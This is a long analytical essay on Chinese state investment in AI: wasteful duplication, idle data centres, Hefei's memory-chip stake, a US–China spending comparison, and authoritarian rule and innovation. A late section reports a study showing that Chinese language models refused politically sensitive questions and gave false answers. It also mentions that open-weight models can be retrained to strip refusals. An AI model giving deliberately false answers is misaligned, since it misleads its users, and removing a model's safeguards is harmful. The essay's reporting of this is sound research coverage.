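Copying between provinces wastes money on a larger scale. When Beijing names a priority, provincial and city governments redirect their funds towards it to show loyalty, and private investors and founders follow, which creates too many similar companies. Each government, investor or founder may be acting sensibly, since a project that matches national policy is easier to defend if it fails.

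China's surge in language models after the release of ChatGPT is the clearest example of wasteful duplication in AI. By mid-2023 the country had at least 130 large language models, roughly 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, which had its own model, called the contest "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". A similar rush followed in humanoid robots, with more than 150 manufacturers entering the market within two years of the government naming them a potentially disruptive technology in 2023.

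Corruption is another risk, because officials and fund managers have wide discretion over where the money goes. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*, a Shanghai commentary that favours state investment, acknowledges failed semiconductor projects and corruption scandals around some state-backed funds. Beraja and colleagues argue that the strong growth of state-backed AI firms doesn't fit the idea that corruption or bureaucratic bias dominates the system, but they warn that government funds need other institutions to keep corruption in check.

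### Idle data centres during a compute shortage

Data centres show several of these problems. A national programme begun in 2022 was meant to concentrate them in western China, where energy is cheap, to serve customers in the east. Reuters (2025) found in procurement documents that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. By July 2025, however, they were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, according to four industry sources. More than 100 projects had been cancelled in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

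Local governments and investors had counted on public bodies to buy the computing time. Many remote centres in the west also missed the programme's 20-millisecond limit for data to reach users, which services such as high-frequency trading require. Other centres mixed Nvidia and Chinese chips, which are hard to combine into one system.

AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats an even bleaker claim from some Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built capacity was unused. All these figures are rough, but they indicate that most of the new capacity was idle.

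Less than a year later, Chinese AI companies were short of compute. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, reported in April that Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were limiting their services because demand had outgrown their computing power. In January, Zhipu had cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level. *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*, by the market research firm TrendForce, cites a rise in the cost of renting good chips since October 2025.

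The glut and the shortage both exist partly because developers need large groups of fast chips that work well together, and a half-empty centre in Xinjiang with a mixture of chips is a poor substitute. Demand has also risen quickly, so the 2025 estimates are probably too low for centres with good chips.

To prevent a repeat, the NDRC tightened its review of new projects in 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also planned to require developers to show that they had customers and would keep their machines in reasonable use. The government intends to use the national computing network to find users for existing centres.

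Sixth Tone, another Shanghai outlet, compares the empty centres with "dark fibre", optical cable that companies lay before anyone needs it. It suggests cheap spare capacity could help start-ups in poorer regions. This is plausible for the buildings and power lines, but AI chips lose value much faster than cable.

The 24.7 billion yuan in the procurement documents, about $3.4 billion, is not an enormous sum, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China as underinvesting in data centres relative to the United States. Sending good chips to places where nobody could make full use of them may have been the greater loss, because China can't easily buy more.

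### Hefei's bet on memory chips

Hefei, an inland city in Anhui province, may have made the most successful of these investments when it backed ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. When CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, chose this business in 2016, private investors thought it too risky because factories were extremely expensive and established companies such as Samsung controlled the technology. The city took an 80% stake in the first phase of a 150 billion yuan factory project, according to Cao's *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan*.

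City News Service reports that Hefei's investment vehicle began with 10 million yuan, but that was only the starting capital and is a poor guide to what the city eventually spent. According to TrendForce, CXMT relied mainly on state money from Hefei and Anhui, the Big Fund and other financial institutions until it listed on the stock market. Private companies, including Alibaba, invested later.

Hefei kept investing in CXMT for ten years, through booms and slumps in the memory market. The AI boom then raised demand for memory. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports that CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026. CXMT is still smaller than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and Fortune (2026) notes that American-led restrictions limit its access to advanced chipmaking machines.

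CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. The issue price valued it at about 579 billion yuan, according to TrendForce (2026), and the company raised almost 58 billion. Its shares rose by more than 470% on the first day, which took its value to 3.3 trillion yuan and made it China's most valuable listed stock. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026) put the Hefei government's paper profit at 1.16 trillion yuan.

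That number seems to overstate Hefei's profit. *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that state investors in Hefei own 33% to 37% of CXMT. A 35% stake was worth about 1.16 trillion yuan that day, so the estimate seems to leave out most of what the city paid. At the issue price, the stake was worth only about 200 billion yuan. More than four-fifths of the reported profit therefore came from a single day's trading, and Hefei could hardly sell a third of the company without driving down the price. Before the listing, Caixin's *Chinese Memory-Chip Maker CXMT Sets Subscription Date for Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported warnings that it might mark the peak of a rising market.

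Even on the lower valuation, Hefei probably did very well. Cao says the city has used more than 220 billion yuan of state capital to bring projects into its new industrial clusters. One stake alone, valued cautiously, is worth nearly that much. City News Service contrasts Hefei with Wisconsin, which pledged more than $4 billion in incentives for a display factory from Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Foxconn repeatedly scaled the project down, and the state owned no part of it.

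Hefei avoided several of the usual mistakes. It made a large commitment to one company instead of spreading its money across many similar ones, and it maintained that commitment for longer than an official normally stays in a post. It also had some luck, since few people in 2016 could have predicted that an AI boom would make memory scarce.

We can't infer the average return from one success. Venture investors expect a few big wins to pay for many failures, and Hefei's paper profit equals about 15% of all the money promised to China's guidance funds. But most of that profit belongs to one city, while other local governments bear the cost of their own failed chip projects.

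### Would the electric-car strategy work for AI?

Defenders of Chinese industrial policy often point to electric cars. Wang counts about 500 electric-car ventures that started between 2015 and 2019 with subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to production licences. Roughly 400 closed after the government began to withdraw subsidies and competition intensified in 2020. The survivors had learned to make cars very cheaply. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38% more.

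This success was expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, describes fields full of abandoned cars, many of them never driven. The solar panel industry also built too many factories and competed fiercely on price. Many investors in both industries lost money, but China gained strong suppliers and cheap products. A government that cares more about building an industry than making a profit might consider this worthwhile.

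Parts of the AI market already look similar. Wang says competition among the many language models cut the price of using them by more than 90%. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed nearly five times as many tokens as in all of 2024. In March 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The car strategy seems to be working reasonably well if the aim is to spread AI at home and win users abroad.

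The comparison is much weaker for frontier models. Chinese car companies could get more of the supplies they needed to expand, so funding another one could add a factory. The state had helped pay for those supplies too. Wei and colleagues list CATL, the world's largest maker of lithium-ion batteries, among the companies that received guidance-fund money. AI developers depend on advanced chips that foreign governments restrict, so funding another AI laboratory mostly adds a competitor for the same limited supply.

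When chips are scarce, too many competitors can slow down the best ones. If ten laboratories each have a tenth of the available chips, none of them can run an experiment that needs half. Failed laboratories eventually free up their chips and researchers, but the computing time they used is gone. In the car industry, failed companies did less harm to the leaders because one company's factory rarely prevented another from building its own.

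Growth also affects the two industries differently. A car company that sells more can build more factories and spread its costs over more cars. An AI company that gains users must either get more chips to serve them or use chips it needs for training its next model. Higher revenue would normally pay for more chips, but it helps less when chips are scarce. In early 2026, Zhipu had customers it could not serve.

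Chip scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to use their chips efficiently, and they can still sell cheap models that are good enough for most tasks. The car strategy may work better for the inputs to AI than for the models themselves. CXMT is a fairly close parallel, because state investors funded a costly industrial product that private investors had avoided and waited years for it to succeed. If China could produce advanced AI chips the same way, the main objection to the comparison with cars would weaken.

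Wang, by contrast, argues that Chinese AI companies don't lack funding, so limits on foreign investment will do little to stop them. She thinks governments worried about a repeat of what happened with electric cars should instead restrict access to their own markets. She is probably right about funding. But the service limits in early 2026 suggest that frontier developers were short of chips more than customers. Closing foreign markets would reduce their revenue but could leave them with more computing power for training.

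## Whether state money can match and outlast private capital

The Chinese state and China's technology companies together invest much less in AI than four American companies do. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) to reach $720–740 billion for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that these plans grew from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion by July. They have fallen slightly since then because Microsoft's outside suppliers are delivering capacity late. By the end of September, the four companies had spent more than $515 billion.

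### Comparing the two totals

The main Chinese investors are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance is not publicly listed, so its figures come from press reports. It was considering capital expenditure of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

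The table below separates annual from multi-year sums, and planned from actual spending. The last two rows are estimates by China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a state-backed investment firm, reported in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*. They include government and private money. Yuan figures are converted at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Spending | Billions of US dollars | Period | Type |
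|---|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | 720–740 | 2026 | Plan |
| Four American companies | More than 515 | January–September 2026 | Outlay |
| ByteDance | Up to 70 | 2026 | Plan under consideration |
| Alibaba and Tencent | 38 | April–September 2026 | Outlay |
| China's national computing network | 300 | Five years | Projection |
| Big Fund, third phase | 51 | Life of the fund | Commitment |
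| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 9 | Life of the fund | Commitment |
| China, state and private | 165 | Several years | Outlay |
| United States, state and private | 563 | Several years | Outlay |

The Chinese companies would spend roughly $137 billion in 2026 if ByteDance spends the full $70 billion and Alibaba and Tencent invest as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. (The first-quarter figure also includes Baidu.) The American companies plan to spend a little over five times as much.

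Other estimates put the gap somewhat higher. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the asset manager Capital Group expects major American technology companies to invest $791 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $118 billion, a ratio of 6.7. The ratio in 2025 was about 7.5. It is falling slowly because spending on both sides is roughly doubling. If each side's spending kept growing at its current rate, China would need about 18 years to catch up.

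Adding state spending narrows the gap further. If the computing network actually receives 2 trillion yuan, spread evenly over five years, and the two national funds also spend all their money in five years, that would add about $72 billion a year and bring the Chinese total to $209 billion. The four American companies would still invest 3.5 times as much, close to the ratio of 3.4 in CICC's figures.

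My estimate leaves out Chinese provincial funds, but also other American investors such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

Capital expenditure also excludes some of what companies pay for rented computing. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for compute, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The prepayments came to about 86 billion yuan, more than Tencent's capital expenditure of 81.4 billion that quarter.

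### How much cheap construction helps

Building a data centre costs less in China, but chips account for most of the bill. A one-gigawatt AI data centre there costs about 160 billion yuan, or $24 billion, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*. The social media company RedNote plans a 600-megawatt centre for about 15 billion yuan without chips, or 25 billion yuan per gigawatt. If RedNote's costs are typical, everything except the chips makes up about a sixth of the total.

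If the same building and power equipment cost twice as much in the United States and chips cost the same, the American centre would cost 185 billion yuan instead of 160 billion. The same money would then buy about 16% more in China, which would reduce the American companies' advantage from 5.3 times to 4.6. But a Chinese company would lose this whole benefit if its chips provided 20% less computing power for the money, and export controls prevent it from buying the best chips. Cheap electricity lowers running costs, which are not part of capital expenditure.

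### The claim of a 23-fold American advantage

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a much larger ratio. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion.

The $12.4 billion figure leaves out most of the spending described above. It is less than a quarter of what Capital Group says large Chinese technology companies invested that year, so it can't include much of their capital expenditure. It also isn't designed to capture government guidance funds, because it measures private investment. That omission matters far more for China, where the state supplies most of the money in investment funds. The China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Chinese figure as the "disclosed total", which suggests that some private deals are missing too.

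The $184 billion that Beraja and colleagues traced from guidance funds to AI firms averages nearly $8 billion a year. Adding that to the $12.4 billion would reduce the ratio from 23 to about 14. This is only an illustration, because the funds did not invest evenly over time and the study defines AI firms very broadly.

Other counts of Chinese start-up funding are also higher. The data provider ITjuzi puts funding for Chinese AI at more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* (Hu, 2026). But three American start-ups, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups together.

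Cheng's article presents the 23-fold gap as a sign that money no longer buys a decisive edge, since Chinese models have nearly caught up. That conclusion is weak if the 23-fold figure omits most of China's spending. The figure is a better guide to how easily start-ups in each country can raise private money.

### How American companies pay

American cloud companies invest in data centres, rent out the computing power, and use the revenue to build more. Until recently, they had plenty of cash left after paying for this. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they invested. In the same months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion of the $498 billion their operations brought in, by the slightly narrower count in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta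 stopped buying back their own shares.

Further growth therefore depends more on investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta up to $95 billion.

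AI companies' revenue has grown enough to justify some of this optimism. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and the company made its first quarterly operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that mostly reflects the company's rising valuation. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million.

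Some of the money that cloud companies invest in AI laboratories returns to them as revenue. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Google has a similar arrangement. Anthropic also earns revenue from customers, so its investors are not the only source of the money it spends on cloud services. But if investors lost confidence in AI laboratories, Amazon and Google could lose cloud revenue as well as the value of their stakes.

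### How China pays

The Chinese state can keep funding a data centre or chip factory that never makes a profit. Lee points out that this funding can't make customers pay for AI services. Chinese cloud companies earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, where price wars keep models cheap to use. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion, from July to September 2026. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the previous quarter.

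Public money has limits too. Chinese local governments long relied on selling land to property developers, and the property slump has cut that income while they still have old debts to repay. Slower growth also reduces tax revenue, which must fund pensions, health care and defence as well as AI. So far, AI has largely escaped a wider decline in investment. China's total investment fell in the first seven months of 2026, but investment in chips and information services rose sharply, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

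The central government could probably afford the computing network even if growth slowed. At 400 billion yuan a year, it would cost roughly 0.3% of GDP, equal to about a third of the 2025 science and technology budget. The IMF working paper put the yearly cost of all Chinese industrial policy at about 4% of GDP, so Beijing could also take money from other favoured industries. Poorer provinces are less able to shift money in this way.

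### The strain on Chinese companies

Unlike the state, China's large technology companies can't ignore profit. From April to June 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan and its net profit fell 75%. The new investment explains only part of the fall, because companies charge the cost of a data centre against profit gradually, over the years they use it. Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps also lost 13.9 billion yuan that quarter. In August the company raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares.

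Alibaba's next results looked better, but mainly because of investment gains. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan, and its share price had fallen about 40% since the start of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Tencent's free cash flow was negative for a second consecutive quarter, leaving it with net debt of 13.7 billion yuan, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. ByteDance's first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

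None of these companies is close to running out of money. ByteDance asked banks for a $20 billion loan and received offers of more than $30 billion, at a lower margin than on its previous loan. But these companies have much smaller profits to invest in AI than the American companies do.

### A bubble in America or too little investment in China

A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that the United States risks investing too much in AI and China too little, and that China's risk is more serious. Much of the benefit of AI goes to its users and the wider economy rather than to the companies that build it, so private investors tend to spend less than is best for society. In the United States, excessive optimism in the stock market makes up for this. If profits come too slowly, investors could lose a great deal of money, as they did when the dot-com bubble burst, but the country would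 still have made the investment.

China has no such stock-market boom, and the property slump and weak demand have lowered companies' profit expectations. The commentary therefore proposes that the state and its banks pay for computing centres. It argues that some projects would be wasteful, but that falling behind permanently would be worse. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence similarly argues that coming third would do far more damage to companies and countries than overinvesting.

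China, however, may have good reasons to invest less. The commentary itself mentions low wages, which give employers less to gain from replacing workers with AI, and American export controls, which more public money can't remove. The idle data centres of 2025 also show how easily a government can pay for capacity that nobody wants. The investor Michael Burry calls American spending "faith-based" and doubts that AI will raise productivity enough to justify it.

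Some of the commentary's evidence is out of date. It describes Chinese AI investment as weak in early 2026, but Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter was more than 50% higher than in the second. Its point about public benefits is stronger and justifies some state support for AI in either country, though it doesn't establish how much waste a government should accept.

### If American investors lose confidence

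A mild loss of confidence has already happened. The four American companies lost nearly $900 billion in combined market value after publishing their third-quarter results in October 2026, and Alphabet's shares fell 13%. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

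If the four companies could no longer borrow or sell shares, their operations would still bring in about $664 billion a year at the rate of the first nine months. That would cover roughly 90% of their 2026 investment if they paid no dividends. They could keep building for years with Nvidia's latest chips and their own designs, but they could not reach the level of investment Bank of America expects for 2027.

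AI laboratories would be in a weaker position because they have promised to buy so much compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion. A New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reaches $807 billion, partly because it includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion. If $800 billion in commitments fell due evenly over ten years, that cash would cover about 20 months of payments without any revenue. A laboratory with less cash or fewer customers would get into trouble sooner. So would a company whose plans depend on rapid growth, such as SpaceX, which intends to invest $278 billion in 2027.

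In a severe crash, AI laboratories might break their contracts with the four cloud companies, which would then lose part of the income that pays for their data centres. If the companies cut their investment in half, to about $365 billion, it would still be 1.7 times the estimated Chinese total of $209 billion, including state money. They would have to cut it by about 70% to fall to China's level. Even then, the United States would have far more chips installed, so China would need to invest more than the United States for several years to catch up.

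An American crash would also hurt China. InnoLight, a leading Chinese maker of optical parts for data centres, earned nearly 95% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase coordinated ByteDance's loan, and Alibaba sold its new shares to outside investors, so both companies are exposed to a global panic. State carriers and state-backed chip factories could continue when private investors pulled out. State money would have its clearest advantage then, but it would be supporting an industry with fewer customers and weaker private partners.

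### If Chinese public finances tighten

Local governments would probably cut back first. They could cancel planned data centres, reduce electricity subsidies and stop paying into investment funds. Start-ups might lose this support just as cities short of cash have more reason to enforce their buy-back clauses. State investors, who are supposed to be more patient than private ones, could then withdraw their money faster.

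The best-known AI developers would be less affected, since most of their money is private. Tencent expects its capital expenditure to stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, followed by positive cash flow. Under these plans, both could keep building for one to two years without much help from the state.

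Chinese technology companies may run short of chips before they run short of money. Alibaba has warned that it may reduce its long-term computing target and investment because of American rules, introduced in November 2026, that restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* in The Straits Times. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, but Chinese chipmakers can't produce enough to meet the demand. Tencent says that its cloud services can run on domestic chips, but its next model will probably take longer to train.

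A long fiscal squeeze could make this shortage worse. Private companies can pay for data centres, but they increasingly depend on chip factories that have needed state investors willing to wait many years for a return. If Beijing had to choose, protecting those factories would probably do more for Chinese AI than building another data centre.

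## Whether authoritarian rule helps or harms AI innovation

The officials who fund Chinese AI companies can also fine them, censor their products and stop their founders from leaving the country. Even so, Chinese language models have improved quickly under heavy political control, and the Chinese police have helped the country's facial-recognition industry grow. Many economists would have expected the officials' power to do more harm than their funding does good. Other authoritarian states have done much worse than China, only partly because of how their rulers govern.

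### Why a ruler might block new technology

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, are the best-known defenders of the view that authoritarian rule holds back innovation. Their book *Why Nations Fail* argues that lasting growth depends on many people having a reason to invent things, and that they have less reason if the government can take what they earn. A ruler may also prefer a poorer country that he can control, because new industries enrich people who owe him nothing and may support his opponents, and because open research and debate help his critics as well as inventors.

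*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) presents a narrower, formal version of the argument, in which a ruling elite that fears new technology will weaken its hold on power is most likely to block development when political competition is limited but the elite still feels threatened. An elite facing strong competition is unlikely to block development, and so is one with a very firm grip on power, because it has little to fear. The model also implies that a foreign threat can make blocking less attractive. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialisation in the nineteenth century while Britain and Germany industrialised.

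This model does not clearly predict failure for China. The Communist Party has no organised rival and regards the United States as a serious threat, which should both make it less inclined to block AI. But the Party worries a great deal about unrest, so it may be less secure than it looks. Because the model is about blocking, it doesn't predict whether founders will invest time and money in a country where the government could take their company.

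### What happened when the police bought facial recognition

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that repression and innovation can strengthen each other. They argue that Chinese police buy facial recognition software in response to unrest, that the software helps them prevent more unrest, and that the companies selling it then develop more products. Beraja was also the first author of the study of guidance funds described earlier.

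The study combines news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats, with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identifies 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies awarded to facial-recognition companies. The companies' software registrations with the industry ministry show what they produced before and after they won a contract.

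Local police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Very roughly, 18 more incidents led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks.

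These figures could mislead if unrest tends to occur where the police were about to buy more technology anyway. To address this, the study uses local weather conditions such as thunder, which affected whether people turned out on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China but have no obvious connection to police budgets. The effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when the study counted only the unrest that weather predicted.

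Showing that the software reduced unrest is harder, because police buy most of it where unrest is common. A simple comparison between places would therefore make it look useless. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually brings people onto the streets, and tested whether it had less effect where the police already owned a lot of facial recognition. They found that a one-standard-deviation larger stock of the software reduced the effect by about a quarter, and a larger stock of both software and cameras reduced it by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

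This step in the argument has the weakest evidence. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually want. The data also come from news reports, so a city that got better at hiding protests would look calmer. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

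The evidence on innovation is stronger. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as a recognition system for shops. The companies that won contracts had not been growing faster than others beforehand. After winning, they also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although only about 1% ever did.

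The likely reason is that government contracts give companies data that few private customers could offer. One contract in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang required a system covering at least 30 million people. A company that trains its software on data at that scale can use what it learns in other products.

Winning any government contract might help a company, so the study also compares police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. Companies with police contracts still produced nearly 10 more products, but the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for company size and contract value. The researchers think this adjustment removes too much of the effect, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. This is reasonable, but if money explains a good part of the effect, a large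 order from a hospital might do nearly as much for innovation as one from the police.

The study counts new products and major upgrades, which the researchers call small inventions rather than breakthroughs. They found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but they looked only at facial recognition and can't rule out that it drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. They also don't claim that repression is the main source of China's success. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja regards the result as compatible with research showing that democracies grow faster. The study identifies one way an authoritarian government can get more growth than it otherwise would.

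### Would the same thing work for language models?

Facial recognition is close to an ideal case for innovation under an authoritarian government. The state is a very large customer and has data that nobody else has. The product makes the government more secure, so officials have strong reasons not to interfere with the companies that make it. Most of this does not apply to a general-purpose language model.

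Police video is of little use for training a model to write software, for which Chinese and American laboratories rely on largely the same internet data. The Chinese state has other records that might be valuable, such as those in medicine and manufacturing, but these would probably help more with specialised products than with general ability. The best language models also need far more computing power than facial recognition does, and a police contract doesn't provide that.

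The main customers also differ, since programmers and private companies buy most language-model services. A laboratory that designed its models for the police would risk falling behind in this larger market. Government orders can still help. Those that led Zhipu to adapt its models to Chinese chips made it less dependent on American hardware, but they did not improve the models.

Facial recognition helps officials watch people, but a chatbot may even weaken their control by telling people about things the government wants them to forget. Officials can also use language models for surveillance and censorship, so they may still buy them, but they have a reason to restrict the product that they hardly had with facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* is good evidence that authoritarian governments don't always hold back advanced technology, but weak evidence that they can produce the best language models.

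### The crackdown of 2021

In late 2020, Chinese founders learned how much power officials had over them. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech that October. Regulators then stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, a payments company he also founded, and Ma disappeared from public view for months. In February 2021 the government issued new competition rules for internet platforms. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April and then warned 34 large internet companies to change their practices. eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* puts the fall in the value of Chinese shares that year at $1 trillion.

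The fine itself did little damage, since it was less than a third of what Alibaba invested in data centres and other assets in a single quarter of 2026. The greater harm was to the expectations of people who might have started or funded new companies. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not. After the rules came into force, the number of investments per month in the exposed industries fell by about 23% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by about 17%. The earliest rounds of funding fell most.

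Rong and colleagues think investors held back because they no longer knew which business models the government would tolerate. Supporters of competition law would have hoped for more investment, since weakening the largest firms should leave more room for newcomers. Rong and colleagues add that other governments have caused similar declines, for example with privacy rules in Europe and California. So authoritarian rule can't explain the whole effect, though China's government acts faster and faces fewer legal obstacles.

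The campaign also spared much of the technology sector. A lecturer in Chinese studies at Leiden University, writing for DigiChina, objects to the phrase "tech crackdown" because the campaign hardly touched chips, robotics or corporate software. Venture capital investment in China reached a record $130.6 billion in 2021, according to Preqin figures reported by the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2021) describes the crackdown as partly an attempt to shift money from consumer apps to what officials call hard technology, such as semiconductors and new materials.

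Both findings can be true. Investment fell in businesses close to the platforms and rose elsewhere, roughly as the government wanted. The result for AI was mixed. More capital for chips was useful, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance now pay for much of China's computing power with profits from the consumer businesses that officials had attacked.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that some companies are safer than others because a government that depends on a technology to stay in power has a reason to protect the people who develop it. That protection lasts only while officials see a company as useful, and its founder can't go to an independent court if officials change their minds.

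### What censorship costs a model

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They must keep their models from producing content that, for example, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. The regulator can audit companies afterwards, and in 2025 it made several of them change their data sources or strengthen their filters.

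In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested how models behave under these rules. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and others from early 2025, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

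Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the American models, at around 8%, so not every Chinese model was less accurate when it did answer.

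Chinese models refused these questions slightly less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the gap between languages. If the Chinese models refused simply because censors had already removed the answers from the Chinese internet, switching to English should have made a large difference. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that companies probably restrict political answers deliberately to comply with the rules, though they stress that this kind of comparison can't prove the cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one released before the rules took effect.

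The study doesn't measure whether censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. DeepSeek's R1 model was competitive with leading American models when it was released in January 2025, even though DeepSeek refused to answer more than a third of the political questions. That suggests any loss in technical ability was small. A company can train a model to avoid certain subjects without reducing its ability to write code.

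Complying with the rules takes time and staff. A laboratory must test a model against questions the regulator might ask, fix the answers and wait for approval before offering a service to the public. Most companies can bear this burden, since 238 services completed registration in 2024. It may be heavier when a model must read and discuss whatever it finds, as in historical research or news analysis. Censorship also gives foreign governments and companies a reason not to trust Chinese models, although anyone with enough skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove many of the refusals.

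### Keeping researchers and founders at home

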